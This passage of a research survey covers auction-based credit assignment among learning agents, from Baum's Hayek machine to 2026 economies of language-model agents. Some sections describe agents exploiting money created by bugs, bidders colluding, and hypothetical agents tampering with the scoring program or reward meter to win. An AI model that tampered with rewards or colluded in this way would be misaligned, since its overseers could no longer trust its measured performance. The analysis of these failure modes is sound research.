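Baum avoided disputes over ownership by selling the whole world as a single item, so only one agent can act at a time and every bidder has to value the entire task, even if it understands only a small part. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the world into separate goods so that agents can specialize and work in parallel. But agents bid on what they observe, and when they observe only part of the world, it isn't obvious which part of the underlying world each good includes. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave that question open and assume that an agent's actions affect only what it owns.

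### Whether bad traders go broke in time

The agents in a Hayek machine begin as random code, so they are not the rational traders in the argument. The Emergent Epistemology Salon, a discussion group, reprinted part of the abstract of Baum's 1998 paper *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* in a 2007 post with the same title. In the abstract, Baum claims a result for rational agents, even ones with limited computing power, and compares it to the first theorem of welfare economics. That theorem says that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. For agents that start out ignorant, Baum only conjectures that such economies can learn in a reasonable time.

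Bankruptcy ties profit to contribution. Other agents exploit an agent that makes bad deals until it runs out of money, so eventually only agents that help to earn rewards should remain. How well this works depends on how much damage a bad trader can do before it goes bankrupt.

A new agent in Hayek3 seems to have only one task in which to make a profit. It starts exactly at the removal threshold, and in the published code every agent pays tax after each task, whether or not it won an auction. This short trial limits what the new agent's parent can lose, but it may also eliminate a specialist before the situation it is good at comes up.

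An established agent can lose much more before the system removes it. One that started with 200 and has built up 1,800 can lose 1,600. It can also lose money in some situations indefinitely if it earns enough in others, as A1198 might. Hayek3's agents can adjust their bids to the current state, whereas the over-general rules in Holland's systems bid the same amount in every situation they matched. A copy of A1198 with more accurate bids could therefore replace it.

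An agent can spoil a task before it goes bankrupt, even if bankruptcy comes quickly. Baum and Durdanovic note that new agents often caused failures, which made the average reward during training lower than the system could have earned without them. They therefore scored the system only on tasks in which no new agent had appeared. They justify this by noting that an operator can stop creating agents at any time and use the existing population. A system that must keep learning while it works cannot stop creating them.

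Bids that adapt to recent sales can also cause a speculative bubble. Suppose agents A and B undo each other's work, and each offers 1 more than the last price. A buys the task for 10, B buys it for 11, A for 12 and B for 13 before time runs out. A has made 2, B has lost 12, and the world has paid nothing. Every sale was voluntary and conserved money, but A made a profit because B's last bid relied on a resale that never happened. If B goes bankrupt and similar agents keep replacing it, A can continue to profit without contributing anything.

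Bubbles of this kind can grow only so large, because no agent can bid more than it owns. Agents in Hayek3 also had less opportunity to raise their bids just because prices were rising, since their bids came from programs that examined the state of the task. Once Hayek3 was solving problems well, the last bid before a reward was on average close to the reward.

### What the agents learned

The main test was a version of Blocks World, a long-standing puzzle in AI research, with four stacks of colored blocks. One stack is a template that the system cannot touch, and the other three contain the blocks needed to copy it. The system moves one block at a time until the first of those three stacks matches the template, and then must declare that it is done. It earns *n* units for correctly copying a stack of *n* blocks, and nothing if it makes a wrong declaration or too many moves.

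The system has only three stacks, so it often has to reach a buried block by moving the blocks above it back and forth, much as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Baum and Durdanovic began with one-block problems and made them larger as the population improved.

The best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block templates in three colors. Hundreds of agents acted one after another, each making tens of moves, with no reward until the end. Classifier systems had rarely sustained stable chains of more than a few rules. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz computer, and the system could then solve a new 200-block problem in a few seconds.

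Three kinds of agent evolved. "Cleaners" removed wrongly placed blocks from the copy. About 1,000 "stackers" each tried a different sequence of moves to add correct blocks, and "closers" declared the task done. Their bids rose roughly in line with the number of correct blocks they would leave in place. If one stacker could bring the count to 13 and another only to 12, the first would usually bid more and win. It would then sell to an agent that could raise the count further. When no stacker could make progress, a closer would win the auction.

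This strategy relied on NumCorrect, an instruction Baum and Durdanovic supplied to count the correct blocks from the bottom up. Without it, Hayek3 evolved a rough substitute and solved problems of about 50 blocks. When they added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code, Hayek3 evolved an exact equivalent of NumCorrect. But this version took hundreds of instructions to run, and after a week the system could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

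The rival methods did much worse. A neural network trained to estimate the value of each position handled four blocks on its own and eight with NumCorrect. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs without a market, at best solved most four-block problems. Baum and Durdanovic ran these comparisons themselves, but they made the task easier for the rivals by signaling when the stack was complete. The results compare only learning methods. Planning programs given the goal in advance could handle 100 blocks in a simpler version of the puzzle, and people can write a program for the full version fairly easily.

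In Rubik's Cube runs that rewarded the system for each piece it put in place in a fixed order, it learned to place about 10 of the 20 movable pieces. In another run, which rewarded only complete solutions, it solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. Every version stopped improving after a few days. As more of the cube is in place, an agent needs a longer sequence of moves to add a piece without disturbing the rest, and random changes to programs were unlikely to produce such sequences.

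The best run on Rush Hour solved 9 of the game's 40 puzzles, and the runs together solved 15. Genetic programming solved none of the original puzzles.

The payment rule also limited which solutions could survive. An agent that earns no reward makes money only if the next agent pays more than it paid, so bids have to rise along the chain. A human programmer might give an urgent first step a very high bid to make sure it runs, but in a Hayek machine that agent would resell at a loss. Because of this, Baum's first version could solve large Blocks World problems only when he added rewards for partial progress.

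Baum and Durdanovic also tried paying agents to invent other agents, much as Miller and Drexler had proposed for Eurisko. These "creation agents" wrote new agents or modified existing ones, and earned a share of the profits their creations made. If a creation agent modified another agent's code, it split the payment with the holder of the rights to the original. After a week, this system did 30% to 50% better than a control that discarded what the creation agents wrote and used random mutations instead. But writing new agents took so much computation that the simpler system did just as well overall.

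### Runs that broke the rules

Baum and Durdanovic then tested their conditions by violating them. When new agents received money from outside the economy, the population learned to exploit it and stopped cooperating on the task. The same thing happened more than once when bugs in the code created money.

The system also failed when the tax was too high. The tax takes money out of the economy, and when it exceeded about one hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction, the population collapsed into essentially random agents. Suppose an agent executes 100,000 instructions on a one-block problem, which pays 1. At the usual rate its tax is 0.1, but at a hundred times that rate it is 10, so the agent goes broke even if it solves the problem. Hayek3 therefore does not strictly conserve money, because it needs a small tax to penalize wasteful programs.

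In the third kind of run, the system picked each auction's winner at random, with odds proportional to the bids. It never got past six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on the Rubik's Cube. Baum and Durdanovic attribute these failures to a violation of property rights, since an owner no longer always sells to the highest bidder.

That explanation may be right, but random choice also causes trouble by itself. If the best of 1,000 agents bids 20 and the others bid 10 each, the best one wins only about one auction in 500. A tall stack requires hundreds of good choices in a row, so the chain would probably break even if no agent took advantage of the rule. Drawing winners at random but making each one pay the highest bid would have separated the two effects.

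The runs with created money are better evidence for Baum's argument, because the agents exploited the loophole he predicted. But Baum and Durdanovic describe all these failures in a few sentences and do not report how many runs they made. They chose most of the settings by judgment and did little tuning, because each run took at least a day and results varied considerably by chance. They found that moderate changes to settings such as the parent's share of profits made little difference.

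### An attempt to rebuild it

Baum and Durdanovic's next version, Hayek4, represented agents as rules that match patterns in a string of text and can in principle express any computation. They reported that it evolved a solution to their Blocks World that works for stacks of any height. Kwee and colleagues describe that solution as a set of five rules.

Researchers who rebuilt Hayek4 found it hard to reproduce. They had to adjust many settings, and they wrote that making the system stable "still seems to remain an art".

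They first tested the system with only the five rules, installed by hand, and no new agents. It reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. They then let agents have children, but without mutations, and progress became much slower. This was probably because the bidding scheme made children always win the auctions, so newcomers kept interrupting a solution that already worked. When the system had to find the rules by itself, it usually learned to copy stacks of about five blocks and then stopped improving.

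Kwee and colleagues changed the original setup by allowing each agent only one rule, adjusting bids with an extra learning method, and paying a fixed reward of 100 however tall the stack was. The failure therefore doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the three conditions are not enough to make such a market learn reliably.

They had more success with a small maze. An animal starts at the left or right end and has to reach food in the middle. On the way it passes through one of two places that look identical, but it has to go east from one and west from the other. To tell them apart, it has only a memory that holds a single 0 or 1. The memory counts as part of the world, so whichever agent owns the world can change the memory.

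After about 1,000 attempts, the agents learned to set the memory to 0 on the left-hand route and 1 on the right-hand route before reaching the confusing spot. The population had grown to 1,000 or more before shrinking to eight. All eight bid 100, the full value of the reward.

One of the routes the agents learned took six steps instead of four. When the animal started on the left with the memory already at 0, one agent changed it to 1, a second moved north, and a third changed it back to 0. The second agent moved north only when the memory was 1, although it should have ignored the memory. Every agent on the route bought the world for 100 and then received 100, so the extra steps cost them only the small tax on computation.

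## Proofs that self-interested bidders can add up to a good decision-maker, 2016 to 2025

In a Hayek machine, an agent's profit reflects its contribution only if agents bid close to the full value of what they buy, and Baum relied on evolution to produce such bids. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, changed the auction to give agents a direct reason to bid the full value. They proved that if every agent does so, the system acts optimally and no single agent can gain by bidding differently.

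### Bids that equal values

The proof concerns a Markov decision process, a model of a task in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new state, with odds that depend only on the current state and the action. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus everything the system can expect to earn afterward if it acts as well as possible. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, write this as the Bellman equation:

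*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × (highest *Q* in the next state)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in state *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, and *γ* is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If chance affects the next state, the last term is an average. Given these values, a system could act perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest one.

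Chang and colleagues assign each action to a separate agent, which controls only its own bid. The agents hold a second-price auction in every state. The winner acts, and its profit is:

profit = *r* + *γ* × (highest bid in the next auction) − (second-highest bid in this auction)

The first two terms are what winning is worth to the agent. If the agents in the next auction bid the values of their actions, those two terms match the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so winning is worth *Q*. In a second-price auction, an agent's best strategy is to bid what winning is worth to it, so it bids *Q* too.

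Suppose a system answers a question in two steps, without discounting. At the first step, either a searcher gathers documents for no immediate reward, or a guesser posts a rough answer and earns 4. At the second step, a writer or a copier finishes the answer:

| First step | Immediate reward | Writer's reward at second step | Copier's reward at second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher acts | 0 | 9 | 3 |
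| Guesser acts | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Nothing follows the second step, so winning there is worth only the reward. After a search, the writer bids 9 and the copier bids 3. After a guess, the writer bids 2 and the copier bids 1. The searcher can expect to sell its work for 9, while the guesser can expect 4 + 2, or 6. They bid those amounts, and the searcher wins, pays 6 and receives 9. The writer then pays 3 and earns 9.

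The system earns 9, the most it can. If it had picked the largest immediate reward, it would have chosen the guesser and earned 6. Neither first-step agent can do better by changing its bid. If the guesser bid 10, it would pay 9 for something worth 6 to it, and if the searcher bid 5, it would lose its profit of 3.

For longer tasks, the proof works backward from the last step in the same way. Honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This is weaker than the guarantee for a single second-price auction, where the honest bid is best whatever the others do. Here an agent's best bid can depend on what the others bid, as the searcher's bid of 9 depends on the writer bidding 9.

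### Who pays the difference

In this example the writer pays 3, but the searcher receives 9. The other 6 has to come from outside the market.

That subsidy can also distort the bidding. After a guess, the writer could bid 50 and still pay only 1, while the guesser would receive 50. The guesser would then expect 54 and win the first auction, and the system would earn 6 instead of 9. A writer that considers only the current sale neither gains nor loses from the inflated bid. But if the guesser shared the money with the writer, or if one agent acted at both steps and planned ahead, inflating the bid would be very profitable. Chang and colleagues call this kind of distortion a market bubble.

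Their remedy is to give every agent a duplicate with the same abilities. After a search, both writers bid 9, so the winner pays 9 and the searcher receives 9. Both searchers also bid 9. The market takes in a reward of 9 and pays out an opening bid of 9, so it needs no subsidy.

But none of the agents makes a profit. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, point out that businesses offering their own models would have no reason to join such a market or to let anyone copy those models. A designer who owns all the subagents, though, can create the duplicates directly. In a market that selects by wealth, zero profit would still make useful and useless agents look alike, and any fixed rent would eventually bankrupt them all. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem because their agents have no budgets and so cannot go broke. A small neural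 network produces each agent's bids, and profit is only its training signal.

Another way to balance the books is to pay the seller only what the buyer pays. Chang and colleagues call this rule credit-conserving Vickrey. With one writer and one copier, the payments after a search would be:

| Payment rule | Writer pays | Searcher receives | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 3 | 9 | 6 |
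| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| First-price, writer bids its full value | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| First-price, writer bids just enough to win | about 3 | about 3 | 0 |

The credit-conserving rule prevents the bubble, because bidding 50 no longer brings the guesser extra money. But the searcher can now sell its work for only 3, while the guesser expects 4 + 1 = 5, so the guesser wins and the system earns 6. The same thing happens in a first-price auction if the writer knows how little the copier will offer. Both rules need competition to work well. With a second writer, the documents sell for 9 again and the searcher wins.

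The problem is worst in a monopsony, where there is only one buyer. Gemp and colleagues simulated a network of translators with one agent for each route between two languages and a $1 payment for each completed task. Under the second-price rule, the platform had to add $0.88 at one point in the chain. Under the other two rules, prices fell to almost nothing, the earlier translators could not cover their costs, and the chain collapsed. Trade recovered when several translators with slightly different costs competed on each route, so the duplicates do not have to be exact.

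In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a close rival helps in a single first-price auction. Earlier researchers had proved that in any equilibrium where agents never bid above their value, the winner's expected value is at least 63% of the best bidder's. They show that this guarantee rises to 82% if at least two bidders always value the task at half the expected top value or more.

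These figures do not cover a chain of auctions. When the writer wins by bidding just over 3, that auction is perfectly efficient by this measure, because the best agent won. But the low price distorts the previous auction by making the searcher's work look less valuable than the guesser's.

### What the agents learned

The theorem assumes that agents know what winning is worth. In experiments, Chang and colleagues had the agents learn this by trial and error. The simplest test offered four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Agents with duplicates in a second-price auction learned bids closer to these values and chose the best action more reliably than agents in a first-price auction or agents in a second-price auction without duplicates.

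In a second test, agents bid to move left or right along a chain of six states, with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end and a limit of 20 steps. Without duplicates, none of the three payment rules led to the best policy. Bids under the first-price and credit-conserving rules fell to nearly zero. Under the ordinary second-price rule, a bubble formed in which the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right, even when both had duplicates. The credit-conserving rule with duplicates learned fastest, and its bids came closest to the true values.

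The payment rule matters even with duplicate agents because they choose their bids partly at random. Two copies of an agent share one neural network, but one may bid 0.70 and the other 0.64, so the highest and second-highest bids still differ.

A third test shows that the credit-conserving rule can fail without duplicates, even if agents know exactly what winning is worth. The best policy alternates between states A and B and earns 0.5 at every step, while staying in A earns only 0.3. The agent that moves from A to B earns 0.5 but gets nothing for selling B, because only one agent there has any reason to bid and the second-highest bid, which sets the price, is zero. The agent that stays in A earns 0.3 and can resell A for the 0.5 that its rival bids. It can therefore bid about 0.8, so it wins every time and the system never leaves A.

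Chang and colleagues also compared their market with a single learner on a navigation task. Both could choose among three pretrained skills: opening a red door, reaching a green square and reaching a blue square. The market learned faster when the green square had the reward, and adapted much faster when the reward moved to the blue one. Fewer of its network weights changed during the switch, which may mean its agents could adjust separately. In the largest test, agents had to undo a rotation and a shift of handwritten digits so that a fixed program could recognize them, and succeeded about 93% of the time.

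These were small problems, and Chang and colleagues averaged only three to five runs of each. The agents' skills were fixed in advance, so the market only had to learn when to use them, whereas Baum's agents also had to evolve their skills.

### Other equilibria, collusion and tampering

Honest bidding is one equilibrium, but there can be others. Suppose one agent's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the worse agent acts every time. The theorem rules out such cases for tasks with a fixed last step, but only by assuming that agents avoid any bid that can never help them and might hurt them.

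This equilibrium still exists in theory when bidders are duplicated, because a newcomer would have to pay 100 to win, but duplicates make it harder to reach in training. If two copies share a network and one bids about 100, the other probably will too, and the winner will then pay about 100 for something worth 1.

The proof considers one agent changing its bid at a time, so it does not cover collusion. In the earlier example of the searcher, guesser, writer and copier, with duplicates of all four and the credit-conserving rule, the writers make no profit if both bid honestly. If one writer stops bidding in return for half of the other's profit, the copiers set the price, so documents sell for 3 and a guess sells for 1. The guessers can expect 5 and the searchers only 3, so a guesser wins. The remaining writer pays 1, earns 2 and splits its profit of 1 with the other writer, but the system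 earns 6 instead of 9.

The theorem also assumes that each agent maximizes its profit from the current sale and ignores how its bid might affect later auctions. This is convenient for honest agents, because the next agent's bid already includes the value of everything that follows. The theorem doesn't cover agents that plan across many sales, for example by taking losses until a rival leaves the market.

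Finally, the policy is optimal only for the reward the system records. If the copier could alter the scoring program and receive 20, its honest bid would be 20, and the equilibrium would favor whichever first step let it alter the program.

### Prices as value estimates

In the two-step example, documents sell for 9 because the best next action is worth 9. At the honest equilibrium, the price of a state equals its value in the Bellman equation, so learning the right prices is the same problem as learning the right values. Standard reinforcement learning can solve that problem with one central estimate, while a market spreads the estimate over many bids.

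Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend this link to their market in separate goods. Suppose an extra kilogram of ore yields half a kilogram of steel, a kilogram of steel makes four bolts, and each bolt sells for 3. The bolt maker can pay up to 12 for a kilogram of steel, so the steelmaker can pay up to 6 for a kilogram of ore. This calculation applies the chain rule from calculus. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses the same rule to work out how a small change in each part of a network would affect the final result.

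The parallel also holds when an agent improves its process. If the bolt maker finds a way to get 4.1 bolts from each kilogram of steel, then at a price of 3 its income rises by 0.3 per kilogram, which is also the gain to the final customers. An agent that takes prices as given and adjusts its process to earn more will therefore make the same adjustments as backpropagation.

An agent that can influence prices may do the opposite. If cutting output from 100 bolts to 50 raised the price from 3 to 7, the bolt maker would earn 350 instead of 300. Whether an agent's profit matches its contribution again depends on competition.

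Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a market can reproduce the calculations of a simple neural network. But their construction gives money only to the agents whose actions match the network's layers, so the proof shows that a market could represent the network, not that trading would produce it. For markets in many goods, they also assume that some algorithm can calculate prices at which supply meets demand, which is often intractable.

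In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski calls backpropagation essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. Backpropagation passes credit back along a chain accurately, but it requires information about how a different output would have changed the result. A system that predicts tomorrow's weather gets this information automatically by comparing its forecast with what happened. A system that chooses an action receives only the reward for that action, not the rewards that the alternatives would have brought.

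Demski argues that a system therefore usually learns to act by first learning to predict value and then using the predictions to judge its actions. He acknowledges that some methods simply reinforce whatever actions came before a reward and let the errors average out, but these methods learn from much noisier signals and seem to need similar situations to recur many times. In a market, the bids can serve as the predictions. Two theories from this period cover when to trust such bids, one for predictions and one for actions.

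### Traders who bet on mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. In the market, a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day, a separate process may prove more theorems, traders bet, and the market sets new prices.

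The traders are computer programs, and the central requirement is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, and it exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss.

For example, about one in ten statements of the form "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" should be true, and no known shortcut predicts which ones for distant digits. If the market kept pricing these statements at 20 cents, a simple trader could sell a share in each. It would collect 20 cents every time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents. Its total profit would grow without limit, which the requirement forbids, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

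Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement. Each day it combines the strategies of a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader would not trade. Each trader can lose only a fixed budget, but its past winnings let it place larger bets. A trader's wealth therefore measures how reliable its predictions have been, and wealthier traders have more influence on prices.

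This guarantee handles some kinds of collusion that the societal auction does not. If a few efficient traders coordinate, one efficient program could carry out their combined strategy, and the guarantee already covers that program. Traders also can't change the digits of pi to win a bet, but in a market on the behavior of an AI system, a trader that could influence the system might bet on an outcome and then bring it about.

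The long-run guarantee sets no useful limit on how long the market takes to correct a mistake. A trader may make a very large profit before then, as long as its profit does not grow without bound. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their algorithm wastes computing power and does not make decisions. It assigns probabilities to statements, but does not choose which statements to analyze or what to do.

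### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a similar market to make decisions. An agent faces a series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It contains many hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and predict its reward. In each round, the hypotheses enter a first-price auction, and each bids its predicted reward or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner pays its bid and keeps the actual reward.

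A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses money when it wins, so it soon can't afford high bids. But an early failure may be bad luck, so every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. In one version, the first hypothesis on the list receives 1/*n* in round *n*, the second receives a quarter of that amount, the third a ninth, and so on. The total allowance paid out each round shrinks toward zero, but the amount each hypothesis has received grows without limit over time.

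Suppose the first hypothesis promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5, while a rival promises 0.6 and delivers it. The first can win whenever its wealth rises just above 0.6. It then pays about 0.6, receives 0.5, and must save up about 0.1 before it can win again. Near round 100, its allowance is 0.01 per round, so this takes about 10 rounds. Near round 10,000, it takes about 1,000 rounds. The agent never stops testing the hypothesis, but the tests become so rare that they barely reduce the agent's average reward.

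The theory has two requirements. In the long run, the agent's estimates of its reward must not, on average, exceed the reward it receives. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it and find that the rewards fall short of its predictions by a total that grows without limit. Together, these requirements guarantee that if one option always gives a reward of at least 0.6, and an efficient program can identify that option, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least 0.6.

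The theory also covers some cases where the reward depends on how the agent decides. In one example, the first option always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent that could predict its own choice perfectly would face a contradiction, because the better option would always be the one it did not choose. The auction avoids this problem by considering only the rewards that the agent actually receives. Whenever a hypothesis wins by predicting a reward of 1 for the second option, the agent receives 0, so it learns to choose the first option.

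The auction takes no account of how a promised reward is obtained. If choosing one option tampers with the reward meter so that it reads 1, a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises 1 is perfectly reliable by the theory's standard.

Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately limit the theory to short-sighted choices. Suppose option X gives a reward of 0.6 but makes every option worthless in the next round, while option Y gives 0.5 with no later effect. A hypothesis that promises 0.6 for X is accurate and outbids one that promises 0.5 for Y. The agent then averages 0.3 per round when it could have averaged 0.5, and the theory's guarantee allows this.

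Selling the right to carry out a whole plan might solve this, but the market would then need a rule for whether the plan's owner must sell it partway through. Suppose a plan pays 12 or 4, depending on a coin toss after the first step, so it is worth 8 on average. If the owner has to sell to anyone who offers slightly more than it paid, a rival can wait for the toss and buy the plan only when it will pay 12. The first owner then recovers about what it paid when the toss goes well and gets 4 when it goes badly, so it can't afford to bid more than 4. A safe plan that pays 5 would win instead. Competition among late buyers would fix this by pushing the resale price up to 12. If owners never have to sell, a rich hypothesis could buy long plans cheaply and keep better ones out.

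Low promises are another possible problem. If every hypothesis that recommends the best option promises a reward of only 0.2, a hypothesis that accurately promises 0.3 for a worse option will win. The theory prevents this only if the agent also considers a hypothesis that promises nearly the full reward for the best option. An agent that considers all efficient programs meets this condition, but a practical system would consider far fewer.

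Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that two such agents playing a game against each other can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where many other learning methods end up defecting. But in an auction where both agents could bid high and make no profit, or bid low and share the gains, the theorem also allows them to settle on low bids.

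## Economies of language-model agents built in 2026

Baum's agents started as random code and needed a week to learn to stack blocks. A language model can attempt a task described in plain English straight away, so the researchers who returned to these markets in 2026 had far more capable subagents. They also had to beat a stronger baseline, because a single language model can often do the whole task.

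### Instructions with a fixed price

In Economy of Minds, which Qi and colleagues published in June 2026, all agents run on the same language model, which training never changes. Each agent consists of a bid, a balance and two written instructions. The first instruction is a wake-up condition, and the second describes what to do if the agent wins the bidding. At each step, the model checks every agent's wake-up condition against the current state of the work to decide whether that agent should act. Of the agents that wake up, the highest bidder acts, keeps any reward and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.

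If the winner has balance *W* and bid *b* and earns reward *r*, and the previous winner has balance *W*′, the balances change like this:

winner's new balance = *W* − *b* + *r*

previous winner's new balance = *W*′ + *b*

This is Holland's bucket brigade with one active agent at a time, except that an agent's bid does not depend on its wealth and never changes. When a new agent first wakes up, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees that it wins its first auction and gets a chance to act. If the competitors bid 3 and 5, the newcomer might bid 5.1 from then on. Qi and colleagues also tried bids chosen by the language model, one constant bid for everyone, and bids proportional to wealth. Fixing each agent's bid when it first wakes up worked best, which they link to the speculative bubbles Baum had found when bids adapted.

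Between tasks, the system collects rent and replaces each bankrupt agent with either a reworded copy of the richest agent or a repaired version of itself. In one programming task, an agent kept requesting expensive evaluations of edits that did not change the score. Its successor had instructions to run cheap checks first and request an evaluation only if an improvement seemed likely.

New agents start with a balance that the published algorithm does not charge to their parents. Outside money of this kind ruined some of Baum's runs. As a partial safeguard, Economy of Minds removes any agent that goes bankrupt during a training task, resets the other agents' balances and runs the task again. An agent that sold a ruined draft to a naive newcomer would keep the proceeds unless the sale bankrupted the newcomer before the next task.

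### Where the bids settle

Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, surviving bids end up close to what winning is worth. For a situation that keeps recurring, let *V*\* be the most that any agent could expect to take in by acting there, counting both the reward and the next agent's payment. Let *β* be the highest bid among agents that keep winning there and never go bankrupt, and *ε* the largest margin by which a newcomer outbids the others. In the long run:

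*V*\* − *ε* ≤ *β* ≤ *V*\*

Suppose the best possible agent would take in 10 on average. An agent that bids 11 loses at least 1 per win on average and eventually goes broke, so bids above 10 cannot last. If the highest surviving bid is only 6, a good newcomer can enter at 6.1 and make an average profit of 3.9. Bad luck may bankrupt it early, but eventually a similar newcomer will survive. The next good newcomer enters at 6.2, and bids keep rising until no newcomer can profit by bidding higher.

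Bankruptcy and replacement thus lead agents to bid nearly the full value of winning, as Baum's argument requires, even though no agent calculates that value. But this result depends on demanding assumptions. There must always be some chance that rewording instructions will make the next newcomer nearly as good as the best possible agent. An agent's payoffs must also come from a fixed distribution, but in a real run they depend on the next agent's bid, which changes as agents come and go.

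The theorem also applies to only one situation at a time, while an agent carries the same bid into every situation that wakes it. Like Holland's over-general rules, the agent can use what it earns in one situation to outbid a better specialist in another. A narrower wake-up condition would solve the problem, but the rewording may not produce one. Qi and colleagues say that bids match values only coarsely, partly because each bid averages over all the cases in which the agent wins.

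### Results on five tasks

Most of the tests limited what each agent could do. In mathematics, a planner, an executor and a verifier could each write only a short passage at a time, and in financial research each agent had only one of four tools. The tests mainly compared these groups with a single agent that could do everything.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Best single-agent rival |
|---|---|---|
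| Competition mathematics, correct answers | 57.0% best run, 43.9% mean | 51.9% |
| Questions about company filings, correct answers | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Open-ended science questions, correct answers | 20.0% best, 8.5% mean | 5.0% best, 1.8% mean |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| Moving data between clouds, cost (lower is better) | 657 best, 673 mean | 930 |

On mathematics, agents built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, and Qi and colleagues cite this result when they say that the market beat the complete agent. The mean across runs was 43.9%, eight points below the score that the model's developers report for it working alone. Trading therefore recovered much of the accuracy lost by limiting the agents to short outputs, but the average result gives no reason to split up a model that could have worked without that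 limit.

The finance test had only 20 questions, so the difference between 60% and 50% is two questions. In chip design, a single agent using the same model had already lowered the score to 43.1, from 80.2 for a specialized search method, and the market lowered it by another 3.8. Still, the population repeatedly found an effective way to arrange the calculations, keeping partial results in fast memory, without being given that pattern.

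The cloud task provides the strongest evidence. Agents rewrote a program that routes data between data centers, starting from a version with a cost of 1,035. They reduced the cost to an average of 673 over three attempts, 28% below the result of OpenEvolve, a system in which one coding agent improves a program over many rounds. The best of many attempts by a group of agents that did not evolve was 999. Economy of Minds ran for 30 episodes and OpenEvolve for 300 iterations, but one episode can include several edits and evaluations, so these counts don't show which used less compute.

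The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from the institute that supported the work, says the improvement did not come simply from dividing labor, because performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market. On the finance task, the results were:

| Version | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| No auction | 48.0% |
| No copying of rich agents | 33.5% |
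| No repair of failed agents | 26.0% |

These figures suggest that most of the benefit came from renewing the population. Removing the auction cut the score by 4.5 points, less than one question out of 20, while removing repair cut it by 26.5. A central scheduler that rewrote the instructions of failing agents might have done nearly as well, although it would still need a way to identify them. In mathematics, changing the rent or the rewards lowered the mean by two to five points. Chance could explain much of that drop, since the original system's best run was 13 points above its mean.

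The science questions provide the clearest sign of self-organization. Nine of the 11 training tasks that the population solved relied on descendants of a single executor. Its instructions grew from four points to eight, which included comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations. The population took ten turns to solve an early physics problem, with a verifier checking the executor's work three times, but only three turns to solve a later problem on protein purification. Verifiers were still in the population, but their wake-up conditions no longer applied, perhaps because the executor was checking its own work. This evidence is only suggestive, because different questions may need different amounts of checking.

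### Whether a generalist takes over

An agent that could use every tool might win every auction, leaving the market with only one active agent. Qi and colleagues tested this on the finance task by adding a generalist with all four tools to a population of specialists. The generalist multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th training tasks, then fell back to a single agent. Late in training, the specialists in searching filings and the web had grown to between five and eight agents each.

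The rewritten instructions may explain this result. The filing specialist learned to match the exact company, document type and fiscal year, and to distinguish company-wide totals from divisional ones. The generalist's instructions became a long list of cautions about everything from accounting definitions to missing years, which gave it no particular advantage at any one step.

The test gave the generalist more tools but not a better model. The generalist's instructions also limited it to one tool call per turn, so it could not use several tools before the next auction. A generalist with a much stronger model, or one that could complete an investigation after a single purchase, might not have lost ground.

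### Agents that learn what to bid

Later in 2026, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a market in which agents can change their bids to increase their profits, which agents in Economy of Minds cannot do. Each agent pairs a fixed language model with a small neural network that learns what to bid. As in the societal auction of Chang and colleagues, each winner buys the task from the previous winner.

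The exact duplicates in that auction bid prices up to full value, which left no profit to attract outside businesses. Gemp and colleagues instead use competitors that differ slightly in their costs, instructions or access to data. They hold first-price auctions, so an agent has to bid less than its full value to make a profit.

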